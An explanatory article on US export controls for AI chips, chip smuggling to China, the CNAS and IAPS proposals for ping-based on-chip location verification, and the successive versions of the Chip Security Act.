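# CNAS, On-Chip Location Verification and the Chip Security Act

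## Export controls, chip smuggling and CNAS before 2024

Under US export controls, the government decides who may buy the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), but it can rarely tell where a chip goes after a lawful sale. On-chip location verification is a proposed way to address this by confirming that an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. Researchers writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the underlying security features in January 2024. Members of Congress later made location checks the core of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025.

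### What the controls restrict

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. These calculations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The leading AI chips in 2023 were two graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). Manufacturers mount such chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and AI companies link the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. A regulator therefore needs to measure both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

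The US Department of Commerce used both measures in its first broad controls, issued on October 7, 2022 through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens.

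The rule added two entries to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that may need an export license. In its 2022 form, entry 3A090 covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain such a chip, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by shipping the chip inside a server. Sellers needed a license to send either kind of product to China, and Commerce would deny most applications by default. The controls also reach some chips that foreign factories make with US technology or software. According to *Choking off China's Access to the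 Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Nvidia and its rival AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips to China.

To comply with the export controls, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the two main chips they were based on, for the Chinese market alone. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put recent Chinese orders for these chips at $5 billion.

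Commerce revised the rule on October 17, 2023, because it had concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones. It dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the processing score under the name "total processing performance" and added "performance density", that score divided by the chip's area. The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. A chip now falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

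| Category | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The entry does not cover chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A seller could ship category .b chips, and consumer chips above that score, to China after notifying Commerce and waiting 25 days, if officials raised no objection.

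Commerce had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the 2023 rule also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commerce would presume to approve most sales to the newly listed countries, unless the buyer had such a parent.

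### How Commerce loses sight of a chip

Most enforcement happens at the point of sale. The exporter applies for a license if it needs one, screens the customer, and looks for what Commerce calls red flags, such as a product that doesn't fit the customer's stated use. Commerce then sends staff to check a sample of buyers. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), counted about 1,000 of these end-use checks in 2021. Roughly a tenth took place before Commerce granted a license, to confirm that the buyer was genuine. The rest took place after shipment, to confirm that the goods had arrived and were being used as declared. Fist and Grunewald estimated the stock of exported controlled AI chips at about one million, and Commerce controls many other goods too. Commerce kept no register of who owned which chip, so its inspectors had no reliable record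 of where a given chip should be.

Diversion, moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that the rules forbid, takes advantage of this. Suppose a buyer in China wants a few dozen H100s. An associate registers a shell company, a firm with no real business, in a third country. Grunewald and Aird thought the most likely places were India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Local demand for AI chips makes one more order look ordinary. The shell company orders a few servers from a distributor, because Nvidia and the large server makers vet their direct customers more strictly. The distributor sees a local company with a local address and ships the servers there, so at this point the chips' location still matches the paperwork.

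The shell company then sends the servers on to China, preferably through a port or cargo airport that already handles many electronics shipments to China. This reshipment is the illegal step, and Nvidia and the distributor may never learn of it. An inspector who visited the shell company would find no servers, but a visit is unlikely because inspectors make only about 900 post-shipment checks a year across all controlled goods. The buyer can do the same with other shell companies in other countries.

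A larger-scale variant uses a front company instead of a shell. The front company is a cloud provider with real customers, and it can order in bulk directly from Nvidia or a server maker and pass a large share of the chips to China. Chinese companies could also rent access to restricted chips without moving them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* described how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented A100s through third parties. A location check would not catch this, because the rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

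### CNAS and its authors

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, according to *Center for New American Security Inc*, the think tank's profile on the donation platform Benevity. CNAS has an average staff of 45 to 50 and seven research programs, including one on technology and national security, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many of its people have worked in government or later move there.

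CNAS takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and publishes a list of donors each year. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, is the most relevant funder here. It recommended a three-year grant of $5,149,398 for CNAS's work on AI policy. Good Ventures' record of the grant, *Center for a New American Security*, dates it to July 2022. A further $8,324,325 followed, according to Good Ventures. Fist and Grunewald's smuggling paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support.

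CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and it says that its publications reflect only their authors' views and that it does not lobby. It would therefore be wrong to write that "CNAS supports" a bill, even when several of its researchers do. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine critical of US military policy, reported on apparent conflicts of interest between the center's work and its donors in the defense industry and elsewhere. A CNAS spokesman responded by pointing to the center's independence policy and public donor list. Those are real safeguards against a donor dictating a conclusion, but they do less to show that money doesn't affect which subjects CNAS studies. In this case, a funder worried about AI risk paid for work on controlling AI chips.

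### The October 2023 smuggling paper

Fist, a CNAS fellow with an engineering background, and Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, published their working paper on October 24, 2023, a week after Commerce revised the controls. It builds on Grunewald's longer report with Aird. The little direct evidence available consisted of press reports of an underground market in Shenzhen and a video on Chinese social media of someone with four H100s. Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023, mostly through independent entrepreneurs. CSIS put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000, though that count may include chips that buyers imported legally before the controls.

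Fist and Grunewald expected chip smuggling to grow. The controls set a fixed performance line while chips outside China kept improving, so the gap between what Chinese companies could buy legally and what their foreign rivals could buy would widen every year. They estimated that Chinese actors could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they made a concerted effort. A frontier AI lab needs about that many to develop a leading model. Fist and Grunewald wanted enforcement to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

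The estimate came from numerical simulations of the two routes, shell companies and cloud fronts, and depended heavily on subjective judgments about how often each step would succeed. For 2025, Grunewald and Aird estimated 1,500 chips through the shell-company route, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 190,000, and 14,000 through the cloud-front route, with an interval from 900 to 210,000. Their overall estimate was 5,500, assuming that smugglers aimed for scale and that governments took no new countermeasures. The shell-company interval spans a factor of 19,000, so it gives very little information about the true number. Fist and Grunewald concluded only that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible, which the simulations support.

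Their first recommendation was a registry of exported AI chips, with a duty on owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy one, together with random inspections. The inspections need not find every missing chip. If *N* chips out of a stock of *S* have gone to smugglers, a single random draw misses them with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. To be confident at level *p* that smuggling on that scale would show up, inspectors need

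*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 of one million chips have been smuggled, inspecting a random sample of 229 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. The Commerce Department made more than twice as many end-use checks in 2021.

To save on travel, owners could mail the selected chips at short notice to one of about 30 US Commercial Service offices abroad, where staff would match the identification number, look for signs of tampering and mail the chip back within a day or two. Data centers already replace far more chips than this because of ordinary hardware failures. The estimated cost was under $1 million for a pilot and $10 million to $12 million for a program with capacity for 30,000 inspections a year. The weak point is the deadline, which has to be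 too short for a smuggler to bring the chip back from China and mail it from the declared country. Returning a chip in time would be easiest in the countries with the busiest air freight to China, which are also among the more attractive diversion routes.

The other recommendations were more conventional. Commerce should consider requiring a license or report for high-volume exports, with approval presumed but subject to conditions such as a visit to the customer's site. Washington should encourage countries in Southeast Asia and elsewhere to run their own checks on buyers. Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year, because its core budget had grown only about 2.5 percent after inflation since 2020 while its duties had expanded considerably.

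### The security features inside a chip

In its October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments, by December 18, on electronic controls meant to limit the scale of AI training rather than to locate chips. The hardware would allow small or medium training but prevent the largest runs. The Bureau's example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with the outside world at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. Each device would identify itself to the others by a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in a tamperproof part of the silicon. Nearly every later proposal for location verification also uses cryptographic signatures and a secret key in tamperproof hardware.

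Firmware is the basic software that starts a device and operates its hardware, beneath the operating system and the user's programs. A manufacturer can add some functions to chips that customers already own by updating their firmware. A well-designed chip accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.

That signature depends on a pair of cryptographic keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A manufacturer can place a unique private key inside each chip, in circuitry designed never to release it. As long as nobody extracts the key, no other device can produce that chip's signature.

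Remote attestation uses such a key to prove, over a network, which chip is replying and what software it is running. A distant computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and software, signs the fingerprint and the number together, and sends back the result. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and the fingerprint reveals altered software. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). This kind of attestation does not by itself show where the chip is.

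These mechanisms fail if someone can open the chip and copy the key or disable the circuit that guards it. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a permanent mark of any such attempt, which is useful only if an inspector eventually looks at it. Tamper-proof hardware makes it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to alter the device without breaking it, so inspections matter less. Commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, as CNAS acknowledged. A smuggler is in that position and can work on the chip in private for months.

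## CNAS's 2024 proposals and how location verification works

CNAS published two papers on chip security in 2024. The January report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, dealt mainly with chips that stop working without a valid license. IAPS then published a paper on locating a chip by timing its replies. CNAS's December working paper put location checks first, and it relies on the IAPS paper for both the method and the cost.

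### The January 2024 report

CNAS produced *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with IAPS. The paper argues that broad export controls do real damage and are still hard to enforce. Officials who cannot tell a dangerous buyer from a harmless one have to restrict both. US chip companies then lose sales, and foreign customers have a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere. If chips enforced the rules, Commerce could aim them at particular users and change them with a software update.

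CNAS's report proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module blocks the chip unless its firmware and software are genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current operating license. Each license is a digital key for one specific chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator renews it periodically. If officials learn that a buyer obtained chips in violation of an export agreement, the issuer can decline to renew the licenses, and the chips will stop working when the current licenses expire. If someone finds a firmware flaw that lets chips run without a license, the manufacturer can publish a fix, and the module will block any chip that still runs the old version.

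Fist also saw uses beyond preventing smuggling. He told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that a protocol could let a company deploy an AI model only after the model scored above a threshold on a safety evaluation.

Location is a small part of the report. The executive summary, which centers on operating licenses and remote attestation, does not mention it, and an undated guide, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites only pages 11 and 12 of the report. The IAPS paper refers readers to the report for a discussion of location verification and operating licenses, which together could disable a chip whose location cannot be verified. Location was therefore one possible input to a licensing decision, and ping-based checks came later as a stand-alone policy.

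The level of security needed depends on the attacker, and CNAS's report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers such as large US technology companies spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers such as shell companies buying for Chinese customers will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers such as a hostile state's intelligence agency spend heavily and don't mind discovery. Most chip smuggling belongs in the covert setting, for which existing chips are not secure enough.

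Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore proposed to start with weak protection and strengthen it. Manufacturers could first use a firmware update to add an early form of operating license to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. They would then add tamper-evident hardware, backed by occasional inspections, and move toward full tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years of work, mostly on physical security.

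Chip companies would have to do most of this work, and they had little commercial reason to. The report proposes an "advance export market commitment", in which Commerce would promise a company future access to a certain market if the company builds a specified set of security features. For instance, Commerce could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The idea adapts the advance market commitments that governments have used for vaccines, in which a government guarantees demand for a product that does not exist yet. The export version needs no public money, because the reward is revenue that export controls would otherwise take away. But the promise has to be credible, and Commerce had rewritten its chip rules only a year after issuing them. A company would be investing for up to four years based on a commitment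 that a later rule might undo.

Under the other recommendations, the White House would set up a working group within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the government would pay outsiders to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing chips. The State and Commerce Departments would also seek common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the chip supply chain.

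### The December 2024 working paper

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, is shorter and more practical. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspection while the chips were in the data center would have found nothing wrong, but daily or weekly location checks might have detected their removal.

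The paper replaces "on-chip governance" with the broader term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and presents three examples: location verification, bandwidth bottlenecking and offline licensing. Bandwidth bottlenecking limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer can run ordinary workloads but cannot train a frontier model. Offline licensing is a version of the operating license, which can expire after a set time or amount of computation. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri urged policymakers to identify mechanisms they could implement immediately, and gave country-level location verification as their only example. They wanted more research before anyone relied on such mechanisms in higher-stakes settings.

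CNAS favored location verification on practical grounds. IAPS had estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million, and Nvidia's H100 might already have the core function in its attestation software. Location verification also reveals little about the user, because it measures only a chip's maximum distance from a server. That is enough to confirm that the chip is outside China, but it doesn't reveal the chip's address or what it is computing.

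CNAS's working paper is noticeably more cautious than the January report about disabling chips. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri explained that offline licensing does not imply the ability to shut down a chip at will, and they did not advocate such an ability. Issuing a license could require several governments and companies to agree. They cited the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in backdoor that gave officials access to private data, as an example of what to avoid. They conceded that some of their preferred mechanisms might prove ineffective or counterproductive, and declined to advocate strongly for any particular technical design.

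The main incentive in the paper is conditional export licensing. Commerce would keep presuming approval for sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates only if the chips had secure location verification, and would presume denial for chips without it. The location data would also show which countries and dealers were leaking chips, so that Commerce could penalize them without restricting the whole region. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Commerce later made one kind of authorization conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named ping-based verification as a possible method. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the wider rule containing this condition.

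### Timing a signed reply

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a May 2024 paper, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne preferred to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to respond, because that time depends on a physical limit the owner cannot change. GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data center, and the chip's owner can fake them. The paper cites a demonstration of such faking that cost about $200. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since anyone can route traffic through another country.

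A single check times the same kind of signed exchange that remote attestation uses.

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server records the arrival time and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

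The last step needs only the speed of the signal. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance, in kilometers, of

*D* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

For example, an exporter might sell a chip to a company in Singapore. If a landmark server in the city sends the chip a challenge and receives a valid reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 km away. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but it cannot be in China.

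If the company has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the challenge and the reply each take at least 13 milliseconds, so the server cannot receive a valid answer in under about 26 milliseconds. The company might leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. That computer can reply quickly, but it cannot produce the signature without the private key, so it has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait the same 26 milliseconds.

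The owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a roundabout route, but this only increases the maximum distance and makes the chip look as if it might be farther away, while a smuggler wants it to look closer. The server can therefore treat a chip that replies too slowly as not having shown that it is outside a restricted country. The time limit should be based on the distance to the nearest restricted territory, not to the city where investigators expect the chip to be.

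Brass and Aarne tested the reasoning on published network measurements, with a landmark server in Osaka. For a data center in Tokyo, the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which put the chip within 933 km of Osaka and made a location in China implausible. For one in Shanghai, the time was 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance was 4,848 km, several times the real distance. The second result means an investigator needs to check the owner's claim that the chip is in Japan, but it does not prove that the chip is in China.

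Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone. According to the undated guide *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor would handle the network connection and pass the messages to the AI chip. The processor must be able to relay signatures but not create them, or the owner could copy the chip's identity to a machine elsewhere.

### Accuracy on real networks

The maximum distance is reliable but often much larger than the true distance, because internet traffic does not travel in straight lines and is delayed at busy points along the way. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

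South Korea is a difficult case for this reason. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reported a typical round trip of 10 milliseconds between two of Microsoft's data-center regions in the country, which gives a maximum distance of 1,000 km. China is only about 390 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need a reply within 3.9 milliseconds to rule out China. An honest owner at the other end of South Korea would fail that test. North Korea is 38 km from Seoul, so ruling it out would require a reply within 0.38 milliseconds.

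Repeated measurements reduce the problem. Congestion can only slow a signal, so the fastest of many replies is the most informative. The undated guide suggests taking the minimum of about 20 and raising an alarm only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. The LessWrong post proposes comparing the signed reply with an ordinary ping to the same internet address. If the ping returns in 2 milliseconds and the signed reply takes 30, the chip with the key is probably somewhere else. An owner who expects the comparison could slow the ordinary pings too, though readings from neighboring addresses might expose this.

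Using more landmark servers also helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements from several servers. Each measured delay gives an estimated distance from a known point, and software finds the region that best fits all the estimates. The results depend heavily on the number and location of the servers.

- Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. The best recent algorithms had a median error below 10 km, with excellent server coverage.
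- Kohls and Diaz (2022), as the undated guide reports, came within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmark servers.
- *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, located internet addresses to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area covered. The guide gives the number of landmark servers in the US test as 450.

These figures come from research on locating ordinary computers, so they are only a rough guide to how accurately AI chips in data centers could be located. They are also medians, so half of the errors are larger. An error of 100 km would matter much more for a chip in Seoul, which is less than 100 km from North Korea, than for one in Malaysia. Later work on chips has been less specific about accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described ping-based tracking as "relatively low precision" and estimated that it was two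 to four years away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) were more optimistic. They rated its effectiveness as high, listed it among the methods that could be ready in about a year, and noted that a rudimentary version already worked on H100 chips.

Near a border, a server much closer to the chip would locate it more precisely. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, describes an extreme version in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*: the chip must send a signed reply to a trusted electronic module nearby in under 10 microseconds. Light travels at most 3 km in that time, so the chip must be within 1.5 km of the module for the signal to make the round trip. This almost eliminates network noise, but someone has to install and protect a module at every site.

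The number of servers also determines most of the cost. Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen would cover the world well enough to detect smuggling, and tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers would cost at most $325,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network, plus less than $1 million for firmware. The "less than $1 million" in CNAS's December paper therefore looks too low for a complete working system, although even the higher estimate is small compared with AI chip revenue.

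### Ways around the check

The 26-millisecond minimum in the Singapore example applies only to signals that travel through fiber. Radio and laser links can be faster, because light travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond in air or space, so they could make a chip seem closer than it is. Using that speed in the formula prevents this and lowers the minimum to about 17 milliseconds, but it also increases every maximum distance by half. IAPS's informal trials suggested that chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail to prove it quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

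Methods that estimate a position are easier to fool. They usually assume that a signal moves at the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light in fiber. If measured traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond, a 26-millisecond round trip would imply a distance of 1,300 km. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct private line to a server in Singapore would then appear to be half as far away as it is. Companies lease such lines on unused optical cable, known as dark fiber, and Brass and Aarne estimated that a strand between the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A chip's owner can also fool these methods by delaying replies to some servers more than others. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, researchers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of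 escaping detection. For export controls, the cruder test, which checks only whether a chip could be in a restricted country, is therefore safer.

An attacker could also take over the landmark servers and report false times. In another study, researchers moved the estimated location by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the servers. Servers inside China would give better readings of chips there, but Chinese authorities could physically access them.

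Location verification doesn't work on a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot track chips through shipping and warehousing, only after someone installs them and connects them to a network. Data-center firewalls also block outside pings by default, so owners have to let the messages through. A missing reply may mean smuggling, a broken chip, a spare in storage or a site that its owner deliberately keeps offline. With a registry of chips and their declared locations, officials would at least know which unresponsive chips to ask about. Timing replies doesn't stop an unresponsive chip from running, but an operating license could.

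The most serious technical weakness is the private key. If a smuggler extracts it from the chip, a computer in Singapore can sign the challenges and answer in a few milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. The check would then wrongly place the chip near Singapore. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by measurable quirks in their hardware instead of stored keys. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

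Extracting a key is still much harder than what smugglers have allegedly done to get past inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. Such a replica can pass a visual inspection but cannot sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as a continuous first check and send inspectors where the readings look wrong.

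## The Chip Security Act and CNAS's case for it

In May 2025, the month Commerce announced it would drop its conditional rule on AI chips, members of Congress proposed requiring location verification by law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the effort in the Senate, and the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from May 8. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the companion bill a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) names seven others who joined him: the Republicans John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood, and the Democrats Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. Moolenaar chairs the House select committee on China, and Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling* traces the bill to that committee's report on the Chinese AI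 company DeepSeek and its use of Nvidia chips.

### What the first text requires

The U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it, covers chips under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List and computers under 4A090. It also covers 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which include products from other entries that meet the same performance thresholds. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every such product before anyone exports it, reexports it to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already running in a foreign data center would be subject to this requirement only if it moved or changed hands.

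The techniques had to be feasible at enactment, so Commerce could not require hardware that did not exist yet. The text left other details to Commerce. It did not mention pings, set an accuracy level, or specify how often a chip must prove its location or who would run the landmark servers.

The second main duty would require anyone with an export license or other authorization to report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering, including attempts to fake the location check. A chip that simply stops answering location checks doesn't clearly trigger this duty.

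Commerce would also have a year to study further mechanisms. The bill's list included ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. Commerce would have to estimate what each mechanism would cost, whether it would slow the chip or create new vulnerabilities, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. It would then have two years to require any mechanism it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted changing a chip's function as slowing it down or installing a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. That is a fair reading of what Commerce would have studied, but the bill required neither feature.

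Two smaller provisions closely follow earlier CNAS papers. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. This resembles the registry that Fist and Grunewald recommended in 2023, but the bill makes it optional. Commerce would also report annually for three years on new mechanisms and on whether countries could receive chips with those mechanisms under looser rules. CNAS's December 2024 paper had proposed a similar trade for chip companies.

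### How the requirement changed

Huizenga's bill became more flexible over the next ten months. A draft substitute of July 15, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the main deadline to one year and gave examples of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
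- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

With this change, a US cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia might comply by signing a certificate, without changing its chips. A foreign cloud company could not use that option and would need audits, pings or another approved method.

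Huizenga carried most of the July changes into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft of August 29 that would have attached the measure to the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The draft was visibly unfinished, giving Commerce two years to complete the study of further mechanisms but only one year to send Congress the results. It also contained a bracketed drafting question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

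The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version on March 26, 2026. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), no longer refers to location. Chips must have a mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether they have gone illegally to "destinations of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". This requirement is closer to what a ping can establish, but the practicability wording gives Commerce room to accept weak checks wherever strong ones would be difficult.

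| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | August 2025 amendment | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Enable reliable verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Methods named | None | Audits, certifications, pings, others | Audits, certifications, pings, others | Audits, attestations, pings, others |
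| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years |
| Can Commerce decline to require mechanisms it finds appropriate? | No | No | No | Yes |

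Only the reporting duty became stricter. Under the March version, a chip that fails to confirm its status would trigger a report after a reasonable time for repairs, even without evidence of smuggling. This closes an important gap, because a smuggler's easiest response to a ping would otherwise be to ignore it.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, makes two objections that hold up well. The first is that improved mechanisms might arrive about four years after enactment, because Commerce has two years for the study and two more to act on it. The second is to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits instead. The Malaysian case in CNAS's December 2024 paper illustrates this problem well.

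The committee vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg reported a voice vote, while Huizenga's release, *UNANIMOUS*, gave the result as 42–0. The release also says the bill requires chip manufacturers to adopt technical security measures. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar credited the bill with "implementing location verification". Both descriptions fit the May 2025 bill better than the one the committee passed, which would let Commerce accept audits or attestations instead.

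The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) is more precise about the mechanisms, which it describes as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". It estimates that the bill would cost Commerce $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to pay the equivalent of ten full-time employees an average of $240,000 a year each. The estimate excludes what chip companies would spend on the mechanisms, because the budget office treats them as conditions of an export license.

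Huizenga revised the text again for the next defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, drops "to the maximum extent practicable" and ties the requirement to recommendations that Commerce must send Congress within 210 days of enactment. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It "may" also include the rule on reporting failed checks, which was mandatory in the March version.

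### The clause on kill switches

The May 2025 bill has no clause on kill switches. The July draft added one, and the August 2025 and June 2026 amendments both contain it. The March 2026 version very probably did too, since the June amendment repeats much of that version's wording. Under the clause, nothing in the measure directs Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

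The clause means that Commerce cannot cite this law as an order to require a kill switch. It does not stop Commerce from using its existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the June 2026 text adds that the measure does not limit those powers. A chip buyer who wants a guarantee against kill switches would need a differently worded clause. Supporters have wrongly described the clause as a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

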